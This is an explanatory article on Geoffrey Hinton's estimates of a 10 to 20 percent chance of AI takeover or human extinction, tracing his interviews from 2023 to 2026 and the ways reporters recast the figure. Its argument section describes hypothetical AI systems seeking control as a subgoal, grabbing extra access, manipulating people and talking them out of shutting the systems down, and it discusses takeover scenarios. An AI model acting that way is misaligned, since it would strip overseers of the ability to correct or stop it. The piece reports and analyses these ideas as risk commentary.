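# Geoffrey Hinton's "10 to 20 percent" estimate of human extinction from AI

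## Who Geoffrey Hinton is and why he fears AI could end humanity

Geoffrey Hinton, born in London in 1947, is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist. His research on artificial neural networks laid much of the groundwork for today's AI, including chatbots, and journalists often call him "the godfather of AI". Since 2023 he has warned that AI systems more intelligent than people could take control away from humanity and might end it, and he has put the danger at 10 to 20 percent. In late December 2024, shortly after he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, newspapers reported this figure as the chance of human extinction within three decades, as in the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*.

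### From neural networks to a resignation

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which is adjusted during training. Engineers can train a network to recognise cats without writing rules for it. They feed it labelled pictures, measure how wrong its answers are, and repeatedly shift the weights a little to reduce the error. Backpropagation works out which way to shift each weight by starting with the error at the output and going backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed. Hinton did not invent backpropagation, but a 1986 paper he wrote with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made it widely known.

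Hinton started graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, three years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the perceptron, an early neural network. Neural networks were then in disrepute, according to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, but Hinton kept working on them for four decades. In 2012 he and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network called AlexNet that won a leading image-recognition contest, and Google bought their small company the next year. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The citation, printed in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), credits them with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing".

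In a December 2024 interview in Stockholm, published by the Nobel Prize organisation as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton shared a lesson from the lean years: young researchers should hold on to an unpopular idea until they find out why it is wrong. "I'm very good at ignoring what other people say," he added. He did, however, take other people's views into account in his 10 to 20 percent estimate.

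He announced his departure from Google at the start of May 2023. On Twitter he said he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). He also gave his age as a reason, saying "I'm 75, so it's time to retire" (BBC, *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*). Wylie (2024), in *Regulations needed to stop AI being used for ‘bad things’*, writes that Hinton resigned over fears that "bad actors" would use the technology to do harm, and mentions neither his age nor his wish to speak freely.

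Hinton had changed his mind about how close the danger was. He had begun that year thinking the threat was several decades off, he said in a lecture at Oxford (Lofthouse, 2024, *We Might Be Doomed, but It's Not a New Idea*). He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his view on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (reprinted in Fortune, 2023). He did not conclude that work on AI should stop. Bengio had signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause on the most powerful systems, but Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic", arguing that China would carry on if the United States stopped.

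On 30 May 2023 he signed a different text, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton was one of the few people to see it early, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. LeCun, the third Turing winner, had not signed by the day of release. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that he had kept it to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about the particular risks and remedies could still sign together. He also wanted people who worried in private to find out how many others did, and the preamble to the centre's *Statement on AI Risk* gives the same aim. Wording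 the sentence so broadly made it vague. It gives no probability or date, so signing it commits a person to taking extinction seriously but to very little about how likely it is.

### The argument

Hinton worries about faked videos in elections, cyber-attacks, engineered viruses, and job losses that benefit the rich. In all of these cases, people misuse AI but still control it. His fear for humanity as a whole is that people will lose that control.

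Hinton's fear starts from his expectation that AI will overtake human intelligence. In the Stockholm interview, he guessed that there was a 50 percent chance of this happening in five to 20 years, then remembered that he had given the same answer a year earlier and changed it to four to 19. He said that leading researchers disagree about when it will happen but nearly all agree that it will, though he cited no survey.

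His own reasons come from a difference between digital and biological minds. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown's account of a talk Hinton gave days after leaving Google, reports his estimate that the language models of 2023 knew about a thousand times as much as any one person, despite having far fewer connections than a human brain. He attributed this to copying. A network stores what it has learned as numbers, called weights, so engineers can run the same network on many machines, let each copy learn from different material, and give every copy the results. A physicist who understands quantum mechanics has to pass it on by talking and writing, which is slow and loses some of the knowledge. Hinton asked the BBC's audience to picture 10,000 people, all of whom know at once whatever any one of them has learned. "So we've got immortality, but it's not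 for us," he said in the talk, referring to the fact that a model can outlive the computer it runs on because its stored weights will run on another.

The only good example Hinton knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He points out that the two are close in intelligence and that it took a great deal of evolution to make this possible. This is thin evidence about whether people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. No one designed wolves to serve sheep, whereas engineers do design AI systems to do what people ask, so we may learn little from animals about machines made for a purpose.

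Hinton answers this objection by saying that engineers do not design these systems in the ordinary sense. They write the program that tells the network how to learn, and what the network turns into depends on the data. The finished system, he said in Stockholm, is "not something that anybody programmed". People are left with the means of control a parent has, which are reward, punishment and, above all, good example. He complained that companies train their chatbots on everything they can get, including the diaries of serial killers. This is a good reason to think that control is uncertain. It is harder to tell whether it is a reason to think control is unlikely, and Hinton does not claim to know.

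AI systems lack the human drives for food, shelter and survival, but Hinton thinks they could still seek control as a subgoal, an intermediate aim that serves a larger one. Someone who wants to fly to Rome, for example, has the subgoal of getting to the airport. Some subgoals help with almost any goal, most obviously having more control. A system told to cut a company's costs could do it better with access to more accounts and with fewer people able to interrupt it, so it might seek both without malice or being asked to. When the BBC pressed him, Hinton imagined Vladimir Putin deciding to give robots the power to create their own subgoals, which he called "a kind of worst-case scenario". In the talk that Brown reported, his argument did not depend on a malicious person. He thought somebody would build in the ability sooner or later, and he noted that some versions of the technology already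 had it. The worry applies only to systems that plan towards a goal over many actions, so it grows as companies build more of them.

Hinton expects that a sufficiently intelligent system would talk people out of turning it off. Models learn how to manipulate people from "all the novels that ever were and everything Machiavelli ever wrote", he told the same audience, and a system that can persuade people does not have to take physical action itself. "We'll be the three-year-olds, and they'll be the grown-ups," he said on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, in an interview that Wylie reported. LBC, a British radio station, carried a fuller version, in which an adult who wanted a group of three-year-olds to hand over power would only have to promise them free candy for a week. The children would not understand what they were giving away. Hinton also contrasts this with the industrial revolution, when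 machines became stronger than people but had no chance of taking over because people were still more intelligent. He ended the Oxford lecture by warning that "no one will turn it off".

Losing control of AI would not necessarily lead to human extinction, and Hinton has mostly described how it might happen rather than given reasons to expect it. In 2023 he said AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". At Oxford he added that rival superintelligences might compete with each other and destroy natural resources in the process. His comparison of humans to three-year-olds in the charge of adults makes a takeover easy to believe, but it does little to show that extinction would follow, since adults do not usually kill the children they take charge of.

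Hinton does not expect anyone to stop AI development. He told the podcast One Decision that the "only hope" is to work out how to make a superintelligent AI that is benevolent and "doesn't want to get rid of people". In the meantime, he wants regulation and resources for safety comparable to those that go into development. *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) quotes his call for those resources, which he made on Twitter the week he left Google.

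Hinton doesn't claim to be certain of the argument. In Stockholm he called people crazy if they said that everything would be fine, and equally crazy if they said that AI would inevitably take over: "We really don't know." A few days later, in his Nobel *Banquet speech*, he said, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." These statements rule out 0 percent and 100 percent but don't imply any particular number in between.

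### Numbers for things that nobody can count

Some probabilities come from counting. An insurer estimating how likely a 20-year-old driver is to have an accident this year can look up the records of several hundred thousand drivers of that age. If 6 percent of them had an accident last year, that is a sound starting point for the estimate, and another insurer with the same records will arrive at much the same figure.

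If two friends buy a flat together, someone who knows them both might meaningfully say there is a 30 percent chance that they will fall out over it, even though there is no record of the same two people buying the same flat a thousand times. Another friend who knows them just as well might say 10 percent. Each number expresses how strongly the speaker believes that the thing will happen, which statisticians call a subjective probability. One way to make such a number concrete is to treat it as a bet. A person who puts the chance of an event at 20 percent should think it fair to stake one pound for a total return of five. Bets help to keep people honest about ordinary events, but they are useless for human extinction because nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

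Hinton told a joke in Stockholm that shows how such estimates can mislead. The call about the Nobel Prize had woken him in a hotel room, and for a couple of days he half suspected that he was dreaming. He put the chance that a psychologist studying the brain would win the physics prize at one in two million, and the chance of winning it in a dream at one in two, which made a dream a million times more likely. The division is correct, but he made up both numbers, and a proper calculation would also have needed the chance that he was dreaming to begin with.

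P(doom), where "P" stands for probability, is an informal term for a person's own estimate of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, usually meaning extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. AI researchers and members of online forums used the term among themselves, partly as a dark joke, before newspapers took it up in 2023. It has no settled definition. One person may mean that every human is dead by 2100, another may mean any lasting loss of human control at any date, and a third may be assuming that somebody builds a superintelligent machine. Two people can therefore disagree about the future while both answering "10 percent," or hold nearly the same view while giving quite different numbers.

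Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is a subjective probability too. He gave it aloud in answer to questions, and did not derive it from a model or a count of past cases. Many of the people who repeat it treat it much as they would a seismologist's estimate of the chance of an earthquake. How a spoken guess came to be treated as an expert estimate, and whether it should be, depends first on what he said.

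## From 10 percent to "10 to 20 percent": what he said up to December 2024

For most of 2023, Hinton avoided putting a number on the risk. By June 2024 he was giving a range of 10 to 20 percent, and when he repeated it on BBC radio in December 2024, newspapers reported it as new. The table lists the occasions up to the end of 2024 when he gave a probability that AI would kill people on a vast scale or take over, and the main occasions when he could have given one but did not. It excludes his forecasts of when AI will overtake human intelligence, which concern a different event.

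| Date | Where | What he was answering | What he said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2023 | CBS interview | The chances of AI "just wiping out humanity" | Between "naught percent and 100 percent"; "not inconceivable" |
| 6 May 2023 | The Spectator, a British weekly | How likely it is that AI wipes out billions of people | "I don't want to give a number"; when pushed, "50 per cent" |
| October 2023 | *60 Minutes*, CBS | General questions about the future of AI | No number; "we just don't know" |
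| By December 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | 10 percent within 30 years, known only from journalists' reports |
| February 2024 | Romanes Lecture, Oxford | No question; a prepared lecture | No number for extinction |
| May 2024 | BBC *Newsnight* | The prospect of AI trying to take over | "A probability of half" that people will have to confront it, in five to 20 years |
| 27 June 2024 (date of the video) | Question-and-answer session with METR | How large the existential threat is | "10% to 20%" |
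| Late December 2024 | BBC Radio 4, *Today* | Whether he had changed his mind about a "one in 10" chance | "Not really, 10% to 20%" |

### Two requests for a number in 2023

The earliest recorded request for an estimate came from Brook Silva-Braga of CBS, in an interview published while Hinton still worked for Google. Silva-Braga called it the most pointed version of the question, told Hinton he could laugh it off, and asked whether they could "put a number on" the chances of AI wiping out humanity. Hinton laughed and said the chance was somewhere between naught and 100 percent. He then added, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say."

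News articles shortened this to "not inconceivable". *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, an online post that transcribes the passage to restore its context, concludes very little from it. According to the post, Hinton might or might not put the chance above 1 percent, or above 10 percent, and he might have had a number in mind that he did not want to state on the record. The transcriber also thought Hinton seemed more worried about bad people using AI than about well-meaning developers losing control of it. Just before the question, Hinton had been saying that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons as soon as he had them, and just after it he complained about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible".

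Hinton was more forthcoming six weeks later, when Lazarus (2023) interviewed him for *The godfather of AI*, ten minutes after the New York Times announced his departure from Google. He said he now saw "a significant chance" of AI wiping out humanity, a threat he had always more or less ignored. Lazarus asked how likely it was that billions of people could die, and Hinton said he did not want to give a number. When Lazarus pushed him, he offered what he called a very sloppy summary of Blaise Pascal, that anyone who faces two alternatives and understands very little of what is going on should say 50 percent.

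Philosophers call this rule the principle of indifference. Someone with no reason to favour any possibility gives each the same probability. The result depends on how the possibilities are listed. If the list is that AI kills everyone or that it does not, each gets a half. If the list is that AI kills everyone, that AI rules over people who survive, or that people stay in charge, each gets a third, and extinction has become less likely although nobody has learned anything. So the 50 percent of May 2023 mostly reflects how little Hinton thought anyone knew. It is still his earliest definite figure with a date and a named interviewer, and it is well above the 10 to 20 percent that later became famous.

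It is also unclear whether Hinton's 50 percent was the probability of human extinction or of billions of deaths. Lazarus asked about the deaths of billions, which could still leave billions of people alive. But a bracketed editorial note in the printed answer describes the alternatives as AI killing humanity or not.

He gave no percentage in the rest of that year's better-known appearances. He told Reuters that AI was a bigger threat than climate change. In the University of Toronto's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he says this is "a time of huge uncertainty" and that he is just sounding the alarm. His largest audience of the year came in October, on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, reports that Hinton could see no path that guaranteed safety and was not sure that robots could ever be stopped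 from wanting to take over. The University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* quotes what he called his main message from the broadcast, that there is "enormous uncertainty" about what happens next.

A few weeks later, a public dispute about the size of the risk gave Hinton good reason to offer a percentage. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said that big technology companies were lying about some of the risks of AI to bring in regulation that would hurt their competitors. LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that some technology leaders exaggerated the danger. In a post that Business Insider quoted, Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he "could speak freely about the existential threat", which did not fit a conspiracy by big companies. VentureBeat covered the whole exchange without quoting a percentage from him. The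 only figure it connects with him is from a proposal he had just made with Bengio and 22 other academics and experts, that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

### The missing source for "10 percent"

Later writers are confident that Hinton began at 10 percent. They disagree about when he said it and what it meant.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates the 10 percent estimate to his departure from Google in May 2023 and describes it as the chance of human extinction within five to 20 years. This is hard to reconcile with what he told Lazarus that same week, when he first refused to give a number and then said 50. The five-to-20-year period also seems to come from a different forecast. In the Spectator interview he guessed that AI might become more intelligent than people in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years", and he has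 given similar ranges for that event many times since. Someone may have combined that forecast with a separate estimate of what happens afterwards.

*辛顿回怼黄仁勋* ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang"), published by the Chinese technology news site DoNews in October 2026, also says he first gave the 10 percent figure in 2023. It describes the figure as the chance of "catastrophic" consequences for humanity, with no time frame, and does not name an interview, a programme or a month.

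The earliest record of the number is also second-hand. Kevin Roose included Hinton's 10 percent among the estimates he collected for a New York Times column about p(doom) on 6 December 2023. Other outlets repeated the figure. In 2024 Valuetainment, an American media company, reported that Hinton "now gives a 10 percent chance" to AI exterminating mankind within the next 30 years, and put Bengio's estimate at around 20 percent.

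The three accounts variously give the 10 percent as the chance of extinction within five to 20 years, of extinction within 30 years, and of a catastrophe at no particular date. Hinton's original words would settle which is right, but no known recording or transcript has him saying 10 percent, as a single figure, in 2023 or at any time before the range appeared. Roose's column is good evidence that he had said something of the kind by early December 2023, and nothing narrows it down further. A year later, a BBC presenter put the "one in 10" to Hinton as his own estimate and he did not dispute it, which is indirect support.

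### The range appears in June 2024

He gave no figure for extinction in the first months of 2024 either. In January he spoke over Zoom to a University of Chicago course called *Are We Doomed?*, and Rivka Galchen, who wrote about the course for the New Yorker, found him cheerful and "apparently certain that everything was going to go terribly wrong". When students asked how well safeguards would work, he said, "My advice is to be seventy-six." He told them that he had timed his life perfectly, since he was born just after the Second World War and would die before the end. Taken literally, these remarks imply near-certain disaster, a much gloomier forecast than 10 percent, but they are also jokes of a kind he often makes.

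In February he warned about competing superintelligences in his Romanes Lecture at Oxford, but he gave no probability of extinction. The probabilities he gave in public around that time were about intelligence. For instance, when University College Dublin awarded him a medal, he put the chance that AI would surpass human intelligence within 20 years at 50 percent.

The *Newsnight* interview in May came closer. Hinton guessed that there was an even chance that, in five to 20 years, people would have to confront the problem of AI trying to take over. This is the probability of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds, so the later "10 to 20 percent" for extinction does not necessarily mean that he had lowered his estimate. Hinton did not do the calculation himself, but if both figures cover the same period and extinction could come only through an attempted takeover, they imply that between a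 fifth and two fifths of such attempts would succeed.

The range appears a month later, in a video of a question-and-answer session with Hinton published on 27 June 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. About 38 minutes in, he says that his own estimate of the existential threat is more than 50 percent, but that he gives "10 to 20" because other people think the risk is lower. He was therefore using the range with specialists before the Nobel committee announced his prize in October, and half a year before most people heard it through the BBC.

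### The *Today* interview

Hinton was interviewed on *Today*, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, in the days after Christmas 2024. Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor of the exchequer, was in the studio as a guest editor. The presenter asked Hinton whether he had changed his analysis of a potential AI apocalypse and the one in 10 chance of it happening.

"Not really, 10% to 20%," said Hinton.

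Javid remarked, "You're going up."

"If anything," Hinton replied. "You see, we've never had to deal with things more intelligent than ourselves before."

He then made his usual comparisons with the mother and baby and with three-year-olds. Later in the interview he said that he had not expected AI to be where it now was, and that most experts thought it would become more intelligent than people within 20 years, which he called "a very scary thought". He described the pace as "very, very fast, much faster than I expected". He wanted governments to regulate AI because he thought nothing else would force large companies to do more research on safety.

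The Guardian published its story on 27 December, and the Irish Examiner ran the same text. The Guardian reported in its headline that the "godfather of AI" had shortened the odds of the technology wiping out humanity over the next 30 years. In betting, shortening the odds means treating an event as more likely. A 10 percent chance corresponds to odds of nine to one against, and a 20 percent chance to four to one against. The line under the headline gave Hinton's earlier estimate of a 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic outcome for humanity".

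Other outlets reported the increase but omitted or changed parts of the conversation. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, called the range "an increase from his earlier prediction of a 10% likelihood". It left out Javid and wrote that Hinton had been asked whether the odds had increased, which makes a guest's comment sound like a presenter's question. DoNews included Javid but expanded Hinton's two words into a complete sentence. In its Chinese version, he says that if the number were to change at all, it would go up, which is probably what he meant.

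### Whether the estimate went up

When the presenter asked whether he had changed his mind, Hinton began, "Not really". His *Today* answer exactly matched his METR answer, so his public estimate did not change between June and December 2024, as anyone who had seen the video could have noticed. The headline compared the range with the older 10 percent, for which there was no recording.

The earlier change, from the 10 percent reported in 2023 to the range of June 2024, might have been a real increase or the same opinion put less precisely. A journalist who wants one number for a list can easily report "10, maybe 20" as "10". The old figure is the bottom of the new range, which fits either explanation. Without the words he used the first time, we cannot choose between them with much confidence.

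The case for an increase is fairly weak because it rests on "If anything". Javid had suggested the increase, and Hinton agreed with the direction without saying how large it was. He then said that we have never dealt with anything more intelligent than ourselves, an argument he had been making since the spring of 2023. That is a reason to be worried at any time, so it doesn't explain why he would be more worried at the end of 2024 than a year before.

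Faster progress would be a better explanation, and the Guardian's opening sentence links the two, saying Hinton had shortened the odds, "warning the pace of technological change is 'much faster' than expected". In NDTV's longer account, though, he mentions the pace to argue for regulation, not to explain a higher number. The pace had also surprised him long before. In the CBS interview of March 2023, he had already cut his forecast for general-purpose AI from between 20 and 50 years to "20 years or less", and he told Lazarus he had been shocked when a Google language model explained why a joke was funny. His forecast barely changed in 2024. In Stockholm, a few weeks before the *Today* interview, he took only a year off his earlier one.

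Another problem with the Guardian's comparison is that the two figures are for different events. Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, so a person's probability of catastrophe can't be lower than their probability of extinction. If Hinton had put catastrophe at 10 percent in 2023 and extinction alone at 10 to 20 percent in 2024, he had become a good deal more pessimistic than the headline suggested. It is more likely that he was answering roughly the same question both times and that reporters described it differently. The presenter said "apocalypse", which could mean either.

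The evidence suggests that Hinton was restating his estimate rather than raising it. He repeated a range that he had used six months before, said that he had not really changed his mind, and accepted a slight increase when somebody suggested it. Even a clear increase would be hard to interpret, because he had told METR that his public figure takes account of what other people think. It could rise because his colleagues had become more worried, even if his own opinion had not changed.

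## Extinction, takeover or catastrophe, and by when

Hinton's estimate hardly changed between December 2024 and late 2026, but the event and the period it covered did. At different times he gave 10 percent, 20 percent or the range between them as the chance that AI will take control away from people, that it will kill everyone, and that something catastrophic will happen. Sometimes the period was a decade, sometimes 20 years, and sometimes he gave none. The same percentage can describe very different amounts of danger, depending on the event and the period.

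### Three events with one number

Extinction means the death of every human. A takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs, whether or not anyone dies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, defined takeover similarly in a lecture in Toronto that November. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth in place of humans. Myle (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, adds that people could not intervene, shut the systems down or change course.

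"Catastrophe" is a much looser word than "extinction" because it can also cover disasters that most people would survive. In a Guardian interview reported by the Romanian news agency Mediafax in *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, Hinton predicted a "Chernobyl" event by the end of 2027. His examples were an AI attack on the electricity supply causing a massive blackout and an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week. He thought people could recover from such an event and that it might make them pay attention. He spoke of it as something that will happen, so if "catastrophe" includes it, his probability of catastrophe must be far above 20 percent.

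Extinction is always a catastrophe, but extinction and AI takeover can each happen without the other. AI could take over and leave people alive, or a terrorist could use an AI that only followed instructions to design a virus that killed everyone.

Most people who worry about takeover would call it a catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity would have lost the power to decide its own future. But the outcome Hinton hopes for is itself close to a takeover. At the AI for Good summit in July 2025, he said he wanted researchers to make sure that the most powerful AI systems are benevolent, so that they can control malevolent ones "because we won't be able to". Machines would then be doing something essential that people could not do or supervise.

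The chance of extinction through an AI takeover is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance that it would kill everyone. If a takeover has a 15 percent chance of happening, the middle of Hinton's range, and a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction by takeover is 7.5 percent, which is below his range. The chances of takeover and extinction can be equal only if a takeover is certain to kill everyone or if other routes to extinction make up the difference. Hinton did not give a probability of surviving a takeover in any of the interviews below.

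### What he was answering in 2025 and 2026

| Date | Where | Figure | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | CBS | 10 to 20 percent | AI will "take over" | None |
| July 2025 | AI for Good summit | 20 percent, "more or less" | Something catastrophic, then the death of everyone | 20 years |
| End of 2025 | CNN | 10 to 20 percent | AI could take over the world | None |
| 9 September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | 10 percent, "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | A decade |
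| October 2026 | The Guardian | 10 to 20 percent | AI wipes out humanity | The coming decades |
| November 2026 | *Firing Line*, an American talk show | More than 10 percent, other researchers' estimate | Human destruction | A decade |

Hinton's CBS interview with Brook Silva-Braga is the best evidence of what he means by the estimate, because the wording is his own. He described the possibility that AI systems will "get much smarter than us and then just take control away from us", and said nearly all experts would agree that its probability is between 1 and 99 percent. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports his "wild guess": "it's sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over". The figure covers both AI surpassing people and AI taking control from them, which would not require anyone to die.

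Hinton's 10 to 20 percent estimate is for AI taking control, and he gave no date for it. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reports it as the risk that AI will "eventually" do so. The headline of PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* (2025) puts a deadline on the takeover, but the article gives four to 19 years as his forecast for the arrival of superintelligence. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported the takeover figure correctly and then mentioned his concern about an "extinction-level event", so readers could easily mistake the figure for the probability of extinction.

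In an interview at the AI for Good summit, the event that Hinton gave a 20 percent chance changed within about a minute from a catastrophe to everyone being killed. In the transcript, published with Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the interviewer Nicholas Thompson says he believes Hinton has put the risk of "something catastrophic happening to humanity" at about 20 percent in the next 20 years. Hinton answers, "More or less, yes". Thompson then borrows Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub, which is lovable now but may kill its owner when it grows up, and asks whether the odds that the tiger eats its owner are 20 percent in 20 years. Hinton calls that a good bet. They then clarify that they mean a 20 percent chance that the tiger eats everybody, not a certainty that it eats a fifth of the people in the room. Both would kill the same number of people on average,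 but only the first could cause human extinction.

Hinton accepted 20 percent for a catastrophe and then for the death of everyone, although the first must be at least as likely as the second. He may have thought that any catastrophe of the kind Thompson had in mind would kill everyone. But he had just described all such numbers as gut feelings, so he more likely heard one question asked three times in different words. By the end of the year, he was again estimating the chance of a takeover without giving a date. Sozai's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns*, a summary and transcript of his CNN interview with Jake Tapper, gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "could eventually take over the world".

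In a *Newsnight* interview, Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton if he put the risk of AI killing every human being in the next decade at more than 10 percent (NDTV Profit, 2026). He replied that people had never created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves. In NDTV's fuller account, he said it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1 percent, and that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me". Derbyshire repeated this without mentioning the decade, and he said "Yes".

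Derbyshire had specified the event, the time horizon and the number. The day before, Jacob Coxon had resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was "correct" and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. A BBC post about the interview attributes the prediction of more than 10 percent to "an Anthropic researcher". Some reports name Coxon, but the description fits Hubinger at least as well, since he still worked there.

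Derbyshire asked Hinton about a chance of more than 10 percent and he accepted 10, a difference that some reporters missed. He called the estimate "not unreasonable", which is weaker than adopting it, since someone could say that while privately leaning towards 5 percent or 20. But he did accept it for extinction specifically. When Derbyshire asked how extinction could happen, he described AI designing viruses and carrying out cyber-attacks, with "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to". He was picturing an AI system that acts on its own wishes, so he probably wasn't including terrorists who use a chatbot.

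Hinton talked to NDTV's Shiv Aroor later that month. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* mentions "catastrophic harm to humanity including extinction", but the reporter is describing what the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI fear. The piece doesn't attribute a percentage to Hinton, so the interview should not count as another version of his estimate.

The Guardian interview of 13 October made the time horizon vague again. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, and Fakti's *Geoffrey Hinton* both report the figure as a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity "in the coming decades", but that wording is the reporters'. Hinton's own remark about the worst outcome was about takeover, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance". A week later, Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) described the disputed figure first as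 a 10 percent or greater risk of "catastrophic consequences" and then as a possibility of extinction.

### Ten years until what

Hinton also told *Newsnight* that he used to think the time window was 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be 10 years or even less, while other people expected it to be much sooner. This account comes from *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) ("'Godfather of AI' Hinton"), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays a Business Insider story. The site presents the window as the period in which the catastrophe could happen.

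Hinton almost certainly meant the arrival of AI that is more intelligent than people. He expects AI to overtake people, so it makes sense for him to say how far away that is, but it would be odd to say that extinction is 10 years away while giving it roughly one chance in 10. The periods also roughly match his forecasts of when such AI will arrive, which he had already cut to 20 years or less by March 2023. In April 2025 he told CBS there was "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less".

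His later interviews support this reading. In November 2026, he said he had been telling people that AI is "going to get smarter than us" and that "it might happen within 10 years", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). On *Firing Line* the same month, he expected AI to become more intelligent than people in three to 10 years. Amar Ujala, a Hindi-language newspaper, reports that he supported other researchers' estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI destroys humanity within a decade. A viewer therefore heard "10 years" twice in one programme, first as the latest he expects AI to surpass people, which he thinks is nearly certain to happen, and again as the period in which AI might destroy humanity, which he thinks is fairly unlikely.

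Hinton himself does not always specify which event his timelines refer to. After giving his own estimate of 10 years, he said that Christiano's lectures suggested "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", which he found terrifying. Christiano had told the Toronto audience that there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. Others presented Hinton's remark as a forecast of three different events. La Nouvelle Tribune reported it as being about takeover, and a social media post reproduced by Freedom Bunker said it was about AI outsmarting humanity. Myle wrote that Hinton was reportedly preparing to tell government leaders of a meaningful risk that AI would kill people within roughly three years.

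### The same percentage over a shorter period

The horizon changes what a percentage means. To compare forecasts over different periods, we can turn each into a yearly risk by assuming that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is *r*, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of the event within *n* years is therefore

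$$P = 1 - (1 - r)^n, \quad \text{so} \quad r = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/n}.$$

A 10 percent chance of extinction within 30 years is equivalent to a yearly risk of about 0.35 percent, if the risk is the same every year. The 30-year horizon comes from newspaper reports of the *Today* interview in December 2024. Foreign versions such as Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024) repeated it, but their quotes from Hinton do not mention 30 years.

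| Forecast | Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent in 30 years (bottom of the range in December 2024) | 0.35% | 3.5% | 10% |
| 20 percent in 30 years (top of the range in December 2024) | 0.74% | 7% | 20% |
| 20 percent in 20 years (AI for Good, July 2025) | 1.11% | 11% | 28% |
| 10 percent in 10 years (*Newsnight*, September 2026) | 1.05% | 10% | 27% |
| 15 percent in 3 years (Christiano, September 2026) | 5.3% | 42% | 80% |

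Ten percent in 10 years is three times the yearly risk of 10 percent in 30 years, and it also exceeds the yearly risk at the top of the December 2024 range. Reporting both forecasts as 10 percent, without their time frames, would hide a considerable rise. Christiano's 15 percent, in the last row, is for what La Nouvelle Tribune calls a "catastrophic loss of control", so it isn't directly comparable with the extinction forecasts. Although the figure falls in the middle of Hinton's range, it is a far more urgent warning than any of Hinton's.

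Much of the movement in the table comes from the time horizons that interviewers and reporters chose, so the table does not prove that Hinton became more worried. His December 2024 range matches a 3.5 to 7 percent chance of extinction within a decade, the period he discussed with Derbyshire. He told her that 1 percent was foolish and 10 percent not unreasonable, and someone who believed 5 percent could say both. The *Newsnight* rate is also almost identical to the one he had accepted at the summit 14 months earlier. If the Guardian's "coming decades" means 30 years, his yearly risk estimate would have fallen by between a third and two thirds in the five weeks after *Newsnight*, yet he didn't sound any more hopeful.

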